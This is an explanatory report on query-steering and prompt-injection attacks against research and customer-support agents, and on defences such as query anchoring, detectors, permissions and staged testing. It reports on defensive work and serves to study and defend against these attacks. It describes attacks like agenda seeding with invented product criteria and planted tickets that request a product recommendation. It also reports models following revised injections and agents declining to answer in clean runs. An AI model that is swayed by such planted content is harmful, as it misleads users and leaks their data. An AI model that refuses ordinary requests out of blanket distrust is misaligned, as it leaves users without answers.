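Pan and colleagues designed root query anchoring for this problem, after their transplant experiment showed how much damage a steered list of subtasks could do. One slanted page can shift the next question slightly, and the question after that starts from the shifted position. Anchoring brings the user's question back at every point where such a shift could enter:

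1. The software stores the original question, $q_0$, when the user submits it.
2. Whenever a model generates subtasks from retrieved evidence, the prompt includes $q_0$ as well as the current subtask.
3. Whenever a model extracts findings from a search and proposes questions for the next round, the prompt includes $q_0$ again.
4. In both places, the new questions should serve $q_0$ while covering different aspects of it, such as its history, geography, mechanisms and contrasts.

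Adding the user's original question $q_0$ to the rewriter's input changes the next query from $q_{t+1} = R(s_t, d_t)$ to $q_{t+1} = R(q_0, s_t, d_t)$, where $s_t$ is the current subtask and $d_t$ is the set of retrieved documents. This requires no retraining or extra classifier. The documents remain in the prompt, so the rewriter isn't isolated from them, but the original question can counteract their influence on the next query.

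In the nuclear fusion example, anchoring cut the share of subtasks that favoured the attacker's account from 77% to 32%. The share of poisoned documents among those retrieved fell from 86% to 38%, and the weighted share of infected claims in the report fell from 48% to 27%. An illustration in the paper shows the agent detecting and rejecting the subtask on sonofusion, but the method has no separate rejection step.

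Pan and colleagues compared anchoring with three other defences on ten questions, with five planted documents in each case. The other defences were paraphrasing, which rewords the query; perplexity filtering, which removes text to which a language model assigns a low probability; and wider retrieval, which fetches more documents to dilute the planted ones. The quality score comes from DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark that compares each research report with a reference.

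| Defence | Infected claims (weighted share) | Report quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 0.50 |
| Perplexity filtering | 29.3% | 0.50 |
| Paraphrasing | 24.6% | 0.49 |
| Wider retrieval | 23.9% | 0.51 |
| Root query anchoring | 18.3% | 0.62 |

Anchoring roughly halved the damage, and it was the only defence that clearly improved the reports. Pan and colleagues attribute the improvement to reports staying on topic. But the quality scores all come from runs under attack, so they compare anchoring with poisoned reports and don't show whether it helps or hurts when there is no attacker. A reminder of the original question could discourage an agent from following an unexpected but useful lead.

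### How far to trust the comparison

The comparison used only ten questions and has no margins of error. Anchoring beat wider retrieval by 5.6 points, while repeated runs in the transplant experiment differed by up to three points. Anchoring's advantage over no defence is much more certain than its advantage over wider retrieval.

Pan and colleagues repeated the test on Perplexica and DeerFlow, where the results varied enormously between questions:

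| Agent | Infected claims without anchoring (mean ± standard deviation) | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexica | 7.5% ± 6.3 | 4.0% ± 4.6 |
| DeerFlow | 15.9% ± 17.0 | 6.6% ± 11.1 |

If the two sets of ten runs are treated as independent, the difference for each agent is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Comparing the runs question by question might give a clearer answer. Still, anchoring reduced the average by about half in all three systems, which is some evidence that the effect is real.

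None of these attackers knew about the defence. Pan and colleagues warn that an attacker could write documents that closely match the original question and so remain among the search results. Anchoring does not remove such documents. It could even help an attacker whose false claim directly answers the question, as "buy a Veldo" does when a customer asks how to improve a weak signal, because repeating the question makes the claim look more relevant.

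Training a model to check relevance more carefully may help against injected commands. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes a model trained to reason about whether each action follows from the user's task. Six families of attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded less than 10% of the time on AgentDojo. In the same paper, tests with fixed attacks overestimated the strength of four kinds of defence, so anchoring's results may be optimistic too. A relevance check is also unlikely to catch an attacker's suggestion that really is relevant.

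### Agenda seeding

Luo and colleagues built an attack called agenda seeding that exploits that weakness. The attacker invents a new standard for judging products and publishes pages in which the chosen product does well by that standard, without giving the agent instructions or claiming that the product is the best.

The experiment covered 20 real product categories, including robot vacuums and portable power stations. For each, the researchers invented five models and scored them on four buying criteria. Every brand was fictitious, so the agent couldn't rely on what it had learned in training. One model led on three of the four criteria and was the correct recommendation. The attacker's target was the third-best model. A language model wrote 18 ordinary web pages per category, such as reviews, forum threads and buying guides. A "sparse" version kept only six pages on the category in question,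 to imitate a subject that few people discuss.

The research agent started with three queries and searched in three rounds. After each of the first two rounds, it took notes on what it had read and proposed two or three follow-up queries. It then wrote a short report with a ranking and a top pick. Luo and colleagues ran the agent 3,520 times in total across Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.

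They compared three attacks. Each used three new pages on three different sites, and the attacker never knew what the agent would search for:

- Promotion: all three pages claim that the target is the best product.
- Promotion with injection: the same pages, each with a sentence asking AI assistants to make the target their top pick.
- Agenda seeding: a buying guide agrees with the mainstream reviews but adds that most of them overlook an invented measure. It never mentions the target. The other two pages, a laboratory report and a technical explainer, show the target far ahead on that measure.

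In one run about power stations, the invented measure was the "Transient Load Stability Index". Kimi-K3 read the guide and the explainer in the first round, then searched for the index by name and found the laboratory report. The model ranked the target, Ampere Flow, first, although it led on none of the ordinary criteria and the correct answer, Wattix Grid, led on three.

The table combines the three models, with 100 runs behind each figure.

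| Attack | Target ranked first, ordinary coverage | Target ranked first, sparse coverage | Correct pick, ordinary | Correct pick, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Promotion | 0% | 6% | 98% | 93% |
| Promotion with injection | 5% | 1% | 94% | 98% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% | 80% | 64% |

Promotion failed because too many other pages contradicted the promotional ones, even though the agent read the promotional pages in every run and cited them in almost all. But at least 96% of reports mentioned the invented measure, which no ordinary page contradicted because no one else had heard of it.

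*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) simulated adding about 13 promotional words to a single page that agents often retrieve, such as a Reddit thread. The agents cited the page in 38% to 51% of reports. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Luo and colleagues, who counted how often a product ranked first, while Zhang and colleagues counted citations and mentions. A few words can be enough to get a product into a report, but getting it ranked first takes more. Zhang and colleagues' agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a much older model.

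Models differed greatly in how susceptible they were to agenda seeding. With sparse coverage, Qwen picked the target in 47.5% of runs, Kimi in 30% and DeepSeek in 7.5%. DeepSeek mentioned the invented measure in every report but seldom based its ranking on it. A model can therefore search for an attacker's idea and write about it without adopting the attacker's conclusion.

The steered query was also only part of the attack. The agent searched for the invented measure in 72% of runs with ordinary coverage and 88% with sparse coverage. With sparse coverage, though, its first, general queries had already found the laboratory report or the explainer in 82% of runs. When Luo and colleagues limited Qwen and DeepSeek to a single round with ordinary coverage, the target still came first in 6.2% of runs, compared with 12.5% over three rounds. With this number of runs, the difference could be due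 to chance. Follow-up searches probably strengthen the attack, but protecting them perfectly would not stop it entirely.

These experiments used a small artificial collection of 360 ordinary pages, a simple agent, and a search engine that ranks pages by matching words. Luo and colleagues present the results as proof that the attack is feasible, not as an estimate of how often it would work on a commercial product.

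### Why the defences missed it

Luo and colleagues tested four defences against agenda seeding. Each figure below combines 160 runs across Qwen and DeepSeek at both levels of coverage. Provenance tagging, in the last row, is their own proposal.

| Defence | Correct pick, no attack | Target first, injection | Target first, agenda seeding | Runs that searched for the invented measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
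| None | 100% | 3.1% | 20.0% | 75.6% |
| Injection detection | 100% | 0% | 20.0% | 75.6% |
| Query anchoring | 100% | 1.9% | 20.0% | 54.4% |
| Verification prompting | 86.2% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 56.9% |
| Provenance tagging | 100% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 74.4% |

Anchoring made no difference to the top picks in Luo and colleagues' test, but their method differed slightly from the one Pan and colleagues tested, which gives the model the original question again while it writes new queries. Luo and colleagues let the model write its follow-up queries as usual, then compared each query's embedding with the original question's and discarded the least similar queries. They set the cut-off so that about 90% of queries in clean runs would pass.

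The filter caught only 39% of the queries that named the invented measure. Those queries were less similar to the original question than normal follow-ups were (median similarity of 0.42, compared with 0.60), but the ranges overlapped so much that a stricter cut-off would also have removed many good searches.

Nobody appears to have tested the original form of anchoring against agenda seeding. It might reduce searches for the measure more gently than a filter does, but it would probably help little, because a search about how steadily a power station delivers its load is relevant to someone asking which one to buy. Anchoring also can't affect pages that the agent finds in the first round, before it writes any follow-up query.

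Verification prompting instructs the agent to distrust measures that only a few sources report and to rely on independent confirmation. This more than halved the attacker's success rate, and cut it from 30% to zero with Kimi under ordinary coverage. But the agent applied this distrust indiscriminately, and much of the apparent protection came from declining to answer. It made no recommendation in 12.5% of clean runs, and under agenda seeding it chose the correct product less often than with no defence (66% against 73%).

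### What the failed injections imply

With the injected sentence, the target came first in only 5% of runs under ordinary coverage and 1% under sparse coverage, and neither figure differs clearly from zero. A sentence planted in a web page seems to influence these models much less than a plausible new criterion does. Wang and Mannby's tests on coding agents also suggested this.

Query steering therefore looks more dangerous than carried instructions in research systems too. A developer who relies on detecting instructions would be guarding against the attack that already fails. In Luo and colleagues' test, the detector removed every page that contained the injected sentence and no ordinary ones, but it flagged none of the pages used for agenda seeding. It also increased token use in a clean run by about 69%.

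Carried instructions may still matter, because Luo and colleagues used one fixed sentence and didn't rework it when it failed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites earlier work in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. The experiment also had no handoff between agents, so it didn't test an instruction that arrives from the system's own rewriter. In a system whose agents can send emails or issue refunds, an attack could do more harm than a wrong recommendation, so even a 1% success rate could be too high.

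### Provenance tagging

Provenance tagging is based on the idea that search results for an invented term are not evidence that the term matters. Every page the search returns will mention the term, so several pages can look like agreement when they all trace back to one site's suggestion.

The software checks each follow-up query for a named concept, identified by an acronym or a capitalised phrase of several words. If only one site among the pages read so far has mentioned that concept, the software tags the query as prompted by a single source and labels any page the agent first reached through that query. The agent may still use these pages, but its instructions forbid it to base its conclusion on them alone.

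With tagging, the target ranked first 15% of the time instead of 20%. Tagging did not reduce correct picks in clean runs, where it wrongly tagged only 3.8% of cases. The improvement was small because the tag appeared in only 21% of the attacked runs. The guide and the explainer were on different sites, so an agent that read both in its first round already had two apparent sources for the invented measure.

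An attacker who knows about the defence can arrange this deliberately. Luo and colleagues replaced the explainer with a second guide on another site, keeping the total at three pages. Tagging then reduced the share of runs in which the target came first only from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference of two runs. Counting sites can't establish that sources are independent, because one person can own several sites. Luo and colleagues suggest checking page histories, links between publishers and when an idea first appeared, but they haven't tested these signals.

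The definition of a named concept also has gaps. "Veldo" is a single word and not an acronym, so a query for it would never get a tag. A company could add a list of product names to the rule, but ticket 4471 and one page on the manufacturer's site would still count as two sources.

### Choosing how much freedom to allow

A developer should give each search the least freedom that still lets it answer the question. The options are a fixed plan, a menu of queries and anchored free search, and one system can use all three.

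A fixed plan is appropriate if someone who had read only the user's question could write down every search in advance. The warranty search is an example, and no page can change it as long as none of its terms come from earlier results.

A menu of queries works when the next search depends on what the system finds, but the useful searches are few and predictable. The developer writes the queries, and a model that reads the findings picks one. As with the fixed list of findings, a planted document can't introduce its own words, but it can influence which query the model picks, so every query on the menu has to be harmless.

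*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* shows how an attacker can exploit such a choice. In its test, an agent looked for cookie pop-ups on web pages, and fake ones inside advertising banners led it to an attacker's site. On a menu of queries, the option to stop searching needs particular care, because an attacker who can't add a search may still benefit from ending the search early. Ordinary software can prevent this by requiring a minimum set of queries.

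Anchored free search is worth using only when a good query needs a name or fact that the developer can't anticipate. The developer should supply the original question every time the model writes subtasks or follow-ups, and keep the agent's other actions fixed. This option is riskiest for vague requests. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and left the agent to do whatever the content called for. A vague question similarly leaves more for an outsider to fill in, although searching differs from using other tools.

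An agent can fill some of those gaps by asking the user. Xiang and colleagues argue that no system design can resolve every ambiguity about what a person wants, so agents should sometimes ask. A shopping agent could ask which criteria matter before it searches, then check with the user before adopting a new one from a web page. This could plausibly counter agenda seeding, but it is untested, and a user may well accept an impressive-sounding criterion just as an agent might.

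In the router assistant, the policy search can follow a fixed plan, and the ticket search can use a menu of common faults. Only the web search needs free follow-up searches, since the manufacturer may publish a new firmware version or antenna revision at any time. If a follow-up would search for a product the customer never mentioned, the assistant can first ask whether the customer is interested in buying anything.

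## Limiting the damage when a bad query gets through

In the original router assistant example, the customer has a weak signal. Because of ticket 4471, the ticket query now includes a request to recommend a Veldo, and the web search is for Veldo boosters instead of router settings. The company can still check the queries, make the agents less likely to obey instructions in them, limit what the agents can do, and filter searches sent to outside services.

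### Checks that ordinary code can make

A fixed output format already limits length, but a length limit stops only long instructions. Filters need more attention. Many search services accept them alongside the search terms to restrict results to one product, a date range or a certain collection. If the rewriter writes the filters, a bad query could drop the one that keeps internal repair notes out of customers' results. Ordinary code can check each filter against a list of permitted values. It should also use the customer's login to set any filter that controls access, so that the model never writes it.

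Software can also reject a query whose embedding is too far from the original question's. When Luo and colleagues tried this check, it missed most of the queries for an invented measure. It might do worse here because "Veldo booster for R2 router weak signal" names the customer's router and his problem.

A more direct check would list the query words that appear in neither the customer's messages nor the staff glossary. The list would include "Veldo", and also "firmware 4.2" until someone added it to the glossary. This check appears to be untested, and an attacker could get past it by steering the search with ordinary words, such as "signal booster".

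How strict the checks can be depends on what the assistant does after a query is rejected. If it gives up, every false alarm leaves a customer without an answer, but if it searches with the customer's own words instead, the search is just somewhat worse. In Ma and colleagues' HotpotQA test, searching with the original question produced the right answer only about two percentage points less often than searching with a model's rewrite.

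### Injection detectors

An injection detector is a model that estimates how likely a text is to contain an instruction aimed at an AI system. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents receive from their tools. Liu first ran the correct tool calls for each benchmark task with no attack to get outputs known to be harmless, then repeated the calls with planted instructions and labelled every output that changed as injected.

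The table shows how six of the detectors performed on AgentDojo, on τ-bench (simulated customer service for a shop and an airline) and on BIPIA (emails, tables and answers to coding questions). For the detection figures, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. The last two columns give false alarms at the default settings.

| Detector | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench |
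|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% | 66.9% |

False alarms add up because a task usually involves several tool calls. ProtectAI v2 would have interrupted 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks. PIGuard flagged a harmless message confirming a password change and gave it the highest possible score.

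PIGuard scored very well on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 BIPIA examples. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used on τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others. Training on the attack instructions evidently helped less than training on the kind of text that surrounds them.

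Liu didn't test any rewritten queries, which are single lines of search terms, unlike emails or tool outputs. The router company therefore can't use these scores to predict how a detector would perform on its queries. The company would have to measure false alarms on a sample of its own.

The subject of a text also affects how often detectors wrongly flag it. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on harmless text about security-related subjects. Models trained to find injections wrongly flagged 38% and 47% of it. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15% but missed many more attacks than the specialised models did. In Liu's test, it almost never flagged a harmless tool output. People who contact a router company ask about passwords, firewalls and administrator access, so their queries may resemble the security-related text in *PIDS-Bench*.

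Even a good detector mostly produces false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one query in 1,000 carries an injected instruction, and a detector catches 82% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 queries, it would flag 82 attacks and 999 harmless queries. That many false alarms is acceptable if the software responds by searching with the customer's own words, but not if an employee has to review each one.

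Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 38,675 web pages containing injections, most of which came from real websites, and made a clean copy of each page. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages in the test set, depending on the format. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% but missed more attacks. The researchers' own small detector had the best overall scores, with false alarms on 1% to 7% of pages, but they trained it on other pages from the same benchmark, which probably inflated its scores, as it did PIGuard's. Several of the researchers work for Perplexity, an AI search company.

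Paul and Nandy come closest to testing a check on rewritten queries, which are a type of agent message. Their combined checks on agents' messages greatly reduced injection through documents and tool results but, without other defences, left injection through the messages themselves at 31%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The detector in these checks had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%.

### Why a detector misses a steered query

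Injection detectors look for instructions, so they may miss a search for a Veldo booster, which contains none. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a small model to read a user's question alongside the retrieved text and flag instructions that conflicted with the question. On test data from the same synthetic source as its training data, the model caught 99.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless text. But it caught only 0.7% of 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, which contain false answers but no instructions. Before the training, it had caught 14.3% of them, so learning to recognise instructions may have made it less likely to flag other attacks.

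Other filters have the same weakness. Luo and colleagues cite a study in which perplexity filters, content-safety classifiers and paraphrasing caught none of the attacks that relied only on the meaning of the text.

Reading the user's question helped Rai's detector judge instructions that are harmless in one context and malicious in another. For example, "Delete all previous output" is normal in a manual for disk software but suspicious in a news article. The detector judged both cases correctly in 75% of 120 such pairs, compared with 54% for the best of the existing detectors, which read only the retrieved text. The router company has the same problem when a customer writes, "Please don't suggest buying anything." A detector that also reads his message could tell that the instruction came from him.

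Rai's design assumes that no one has tampered with the question. If the router company gave the detector the rewritten web query, pages about the Veldo would seem relevant. The company should give it the customer's original question instead.

### Marking the query as data

Even if the ticket query passes every check with its planted request intact, the ticket-archive agent will be less likely to obey the request when its prompt presents the query as data. The developer can instruct the agent to search the archive for the subject given in a marked field and to ignore any request in that field about the reply. The customer's original question should appear separately, labelled as coming from the user.

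Older models benefited from this kind of separation. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, ran 847 attacks on RAG systems using seven models from 2023. Filtering the retrieved text reduced the success rate from 73.2% to 41.0%. When they also marked that text as reference material and warned the model about injections, the rate fell to 23.4%. Checking the finished answers as well brought it down to 8.7%, with false alarms on 5.7% of harmless material. These results show that the protections complement one another, but they are weak evidence about current models.

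Training can make models give such labels more weight. The best-known methods date from 2024 and 2025. As Luo and colleagues explain, the instruction hierarchy prioritizes instructions by their source, while StruQ and SecAlign train a model to follow only instructions that arrive in a designated channel.

These methods depend on the software labelling each text correctly, and a rewritten query is easy to mislabel. Because the query comes from the system's own rewriter, a developer may well send it to the next agent as the user's message. The agent's training would then make it more likely to follow the planted request. The query should go in the channel with the least authority, the one for tool results and documents.

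Paul and Nandy also had each agent sign its messages cryptographically and attach a record of which agents had contributed to them. In their tests, this cut injection through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%. All four of their defences together cut it to 1.2%. Signing would stop an outsider from impersonating the rewriter or changing a query in transit, as in PIDP-Attack. But when ticket 4471 misleads the real rewriter, the bad query still has a valid signature. The record would help only if it also listed the documents the rewriter had read.

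### How well current models resist injection

Chen and colleagues also tested whether seven models, working as browser agents, would follow injections on web pages. They used 1,024 tasks and first tried each injection as they had found it. When one failed, they revised it based on what the agent had done, up to a limit of 64 attempts. The last two columns separate the revised attacks meant to change the agent's answer from those meant to change something in an application.

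| Model | Original injection succeeded | Succeeded after revision | Revised, changes the answer | Revised, changes an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
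| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The first column overstates how close these models are to solving the problem, because revised attacks beat GPT-5.5 on nearly two-thirds of the tasks here. GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test of delegated tasks, but that test used a fixed set. Attackers who adapt have repeatedly defeated defences that did well on fixed sets of attacks.

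The gap between the last two columns matters for the router assistant because recommending a Veldo only changes an answer, and the models did worst on attacks of that kind. Sonnet 5 was five times as likely to give the answer an attacker wanted as to make a change in an application.

A model may also recognise an injection when asked about it but still follow it while working on something else. In a separate test with unrevised injections, Chen and colleagues ran 15 models both as agents and as detectors asked only to look for injections. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection as an agent, it flagged the same page as a detector. A developer should therefore inspect the query in a separate call instead of relying on the agent to notice a problem as it works.

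These tests covered injections in web pages, not messages between agents, and left GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 out of the revised attacks. Paul and Nandy did test messages between agents, but on models from 2024. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested them on newer models but used fixed attacks. It is still unknown how often a current model would follow an instruction from its own system's rewriter after an attacker had refined the wording.

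### Permissions

If an agent does follow a bad query, its permissions determine how much harm it can do. Each agent should be able to do only what its job requires, and only what the customer it is serving is entitled to do. If $T_a$ is the set of actions that agent $a$ needs for its job and $U$ is the set that the customer may take, the agent's permissions should be

$$P_a = T_a \cap U.$$

The router assistant breaks this rule. Customers have no right to read each other's tickets, yet the ticket-archive agent can read all of them on any customer's behalf. A bad query that mentioned a street might put a neighbour's complaint in the reply. The company could fix this by having the agent search a separate collection of solved problems that any customer may see, with names and addresses removed.

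The limits have to be enforced by the software around the model, because an injected instruction can override a rule in a prompt. The tool limits that Paul and Nandy tested were enforced in software, but they depended only on each agent's role, so the results don't show how well limits based on the user's permissions would work. With these limits in place, the rate of injection through messages between agents was still 31%.

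Some permitted actions need another check. Suppose the company lets the assistant order accessories and charge them to a customer's account. Before the assistant places an order, ordinary code should compare the order with the customer's original messages and his account. Code can't reliably interpret a free-text request, but it can check whether he named the product, whether the delivery address is his and whether the price is below a limit. The customer with weak signal never mentioned a Veldo, so the software would ask him before ordering one. The code must not use the rewritten query for this check, because that query does mention a Veldo.

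This check will sometimes interrupt people unnecessarily. A customer who writes "Order whatever will fix it" hasn't named a product, so he will have to confirm any order. And no permission check will stop the assistant from recommending a Veldo, because the assistant is meant to give advice.

### What a web search can disclose

A web query that includes a customer's name or address discloses that information to the search provider. A series of harmless-looking queries can also reveal something that no single query contains.

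*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella et al., 2026) measured this risk with 1,001 research tasks, most of which required both a company's private documents and public web pages. In one example, an agent searched the web twice for how much online traffic grew in 2020 at a company called Lee's Market. It found the figure, 15%, in a private document and used it in a web search on another subject. Someone who saw all three queries could work out that the company's traffic grew by 15%.

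The researchers gave another model only the web queries, in order, and asked it to recover private facts. They counted a run as a leak if that model recovered at least part of a private fact. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, after different kinds of training.

| Version of the agent | Solved the whole task | Leaked private information |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7% | 34.0% |
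| Trained only to solve tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve tasks and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| The same, with every name removed from web queries | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Training the agent only to solve tasks made it leak more, partly because it searched the web about twice as often. Telling the original model to avoid leaks reduced them only to 25.5%, mainly by making it search less.

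The better remedy, which the researchers call Privacy-Aware Deep Research, adds a penalty for leaks during training. A classifier estimates the probability $P$ that a set of queries reveals something private. Let $w$ be the agent's latest batch of queries, $W$ the recent queries including that batch, and $W \setminus w$ the same queries without it. With a threshold of 0.5, the two possible penalties are

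$$c_{\text{direct}} = \max(0,\; P(w) - 0.5),$$

$$c_{\text{mosaic}} = \max\bigl(0,\; P(W) - \max(P(W \setminus w),\; 0.5)\bigr).$$

The agent loses the larger of the direct penalty and the mosaic penalty from its reward. For example, a new batch of queries might have a leak probability of 0.2 by itself, while the earlier queries have 0.4 and all of them together have 0.9. The direct penalty is then zero, but the mosaic penalty is 0.4, because combining the new batch with the earlier queries made a leak more likely.

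After this training, the agent still searched the web more often than the original model (5.1 queries per task instead of 3.8), but it put less private information into its queries. The share that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%. When Claude Opus 4.7 acted as the observer on 100 of the tasks, it found more leaks in every version, but privacy training still cut the leak rate from 52.0% to 14.3%.

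The test gave the observer every query from a single task, in order, whereas a real search provider may see them mixed with other people's. The researchers also tried the training only on small models. Removing private details from queries doesn't hide everything. Luo and colleagues cite work in which researchers inferred a user's hidden prompt from the sequence of websites an agent visited and data about its network traffic.

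No attacker changed the queries in these tasks. An agent that has learned to leave out private details might still include them if a planted instruction asked for them. A separate filter that removes names and addresses is a useful second protection because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. One of Gurung and colleagues' filters removes names that the agent has seen in private documents. In the Veldo attack, a similar filter could remove "Veldo" from the web query because the name came from a ticket, but the remaining query would still be about boosters.

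### All four protections in the router assistant

The table shows how the protections apply to the three queries. It also covers two failures that the original attack didn't include: an attempt to order a Veldo and a web query containing the customer's address.

| Failure | Checks on the query | Marking and training | Permissions | Web-search filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket query asks for a Veldo recommendation | A detector may catch it | The agent is less likely to obey | No effect | No effect, because this search stays inside the company |
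| The web query searches for the Veldo | The check for new words catches the name, but a detector doesn't | No effect | No effect | May remove the name, but the search is still about boosters |
| An agent tries to order a Veldo | May catch the query that prompted it | May prevent the attempt | Stops the order until the customer agrees | No effect |
| The web query contains the customer's address | The check for new words misses it if he typed it himself | No effect | No effect | Catches it |
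| No query asks about router settings | Not caught directly | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The missing search for settings is the hardest failure to catch, because every query the software inspects could be harmless. If the check for new words rejects the Veldo query, the assistant will search with the customer's own words and may find the setting. If nothing triggers that fallback, he may never hear about the setting. The company could always run his original question as an additional web search, after removing any personal details, so that finding the setting doesn't depend on a check rejecting a query.

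## Testing whether the protections work

The router company can't tell from published scores how often, in its own assistant, a detector would miss a request to recommend a Veldo or an agent would follow one. Those scores come from other models, documents and prompts, and none comes from a system in which one rewriter feeds several agents. The company can measure these rates by planting harmless text in a copy of the assistant and recording how far the text gets.

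### A closed copy and harmless markers

Tests should run on a copy of the assistant that uses the same models, prompts, retriever and settings as the real one. The copy should search a test archive and saved web pages, and it should have no way to contact customers or place orders. Luo and colleagues recommend saved snapshots of the web because tests on live pages aren't repeatable. Planting pages on the live web could also mislead real people.

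Each planted text contains a marker, something harmless that would not otherwise appear in a query. An invented product name is the easiest marker to track because software can search for it in every prompt and output. The tester should first confirm that the name appears nowhere else in the archive or the saved pages, as Luo and colleagues did with their invented measures. Searching for a name won't detect text that steers queries using ordinary words, so some trials should use an irrelevant topic as the marker, such as cleaning aquarium filters. A person or a separate model has to judge whether each query has moved towards that topic.

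*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) used a random code as a marker in 764 runs with five models, and tracked whether each agent encountered the code, stored it, passed it on and acted on it. A code is a good marker for carried instructions but probably a poor one for query steering, because a rewriter is unlikely to add random characters to improve a search.

The tests should cover every route by which injected text can reach the assistant: archived tickets, web pages from the first round, text that a customer pastes, and changes made in transit. Using a different marker for each route shows which one let the text through.

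### Recording each stage

If the tester records only whether the final answer changed, the result doesn't show which component to repair. *Kill-Chain Canaries* makes this complaint about most tests of multi-agent systems. For the router assistant, the tester should record six things separately:

| Event | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The retriever returned the planted text | The retriever's results |
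| The text reached the rewriter | The full prompt that the software sent to the rewriter |
| The query changed | The rewriter's output |
| One agent's output changed | Each agent's finding |
| All the agents' outputs changed | The same findings, compared within one run |
| The final answer changed | The reply that the customer would receive |

The first two events can differ because the software may shorten a ticket or send it only to the ticket-archive agent. To decide whether a query or finding has changed, the tester needs several runs of the same question without the planted text. Only a marker or a different subject should count as a change.

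Stage-by-stage records can show an attack's influence where the final rankings don't. In Luo and colleagues' results for agenda seeding, DeepSeek mentioned the invented measure in every report but put the attacker's product in its top two in only 7.5% of runs. A tester who had only the final rankings might have concluded that DeepSeek never took up the attacker's idea.

### Finding the stage to fix first

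Suppose the company runs 200 trials on its original assistant, pairing each of 50 customer questions with four planted texts. The planted text reaches the rewriter in 160 trials, the query changes in 40 of those, and the final answer changes in 24 of those 40. The intervals in the table show which true rates would fit these counts reasonably well if the trials were independent.

| Step | Trials | Rate | 95% interval |
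|---|---|---|---|
| The text reaches the rewriter | 160 of 200 | 80% | 74–85% |
| The query then changes | 40 of 160 | 25% | 19–32% |
| The final answer then changes | 24 of 40 | 60% | 45–74% |
| All three steps | 24 of 200 | 12% | 8–17% |

The overall rate is the product of the three steps:

$$0.80 \times 0.25 \times 0.60 = 0.12.$$

Halving any one of these rates would halve the overall rate, so the company should start with the one it can lower furthest, which is the first. The rewriter doesn't need customers' tickets, and replacing them with a staff glossary would cut this route's rate from 80% to zero.

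Of the 160 texts that reached the rewriter, 120 had no effect on the query, but an attacker can raise the second rate by revising the text. If that rate rose from 25% to 90%, the overall rate would be 43%, though removing the tickets would still stop the attack.

The agents' outputs help explain the third rate. Suppose at least one finding changed in 30 of the 40 trials with a bad query. The agents then stopped the problem in the other ten trials, while the drafting call and the answer checker stopped it in only six of the 30. The next step would be to improve the checker, first by giving it the customer's original question.

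The tester should separately count answers that change although the queries don't, because the ticket-archive agent can still read a planted ticket directly.

### What zero failures can show

After isolating the rewriter, the company repeats the 200 trials and no query changes. This doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If each trial has an independent probability $p$ of changing the query, the probability of seeing no changes is $(1-p)^{200}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

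$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05,$$

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%.$$

Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of the limit. The company would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to bring it down to 0.1%. The same calculation applies to published results. In one test described below, an attack failed on all 40 tasks, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

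The company should count only trials that tested the protection. If it had kept the tickets and added a warning to the rewriter's prompt, the 40 trials in which the text never reached the rewriter would not have tested the warning. The limit would then be 1.9%, calculated from the remaining 160 trials.

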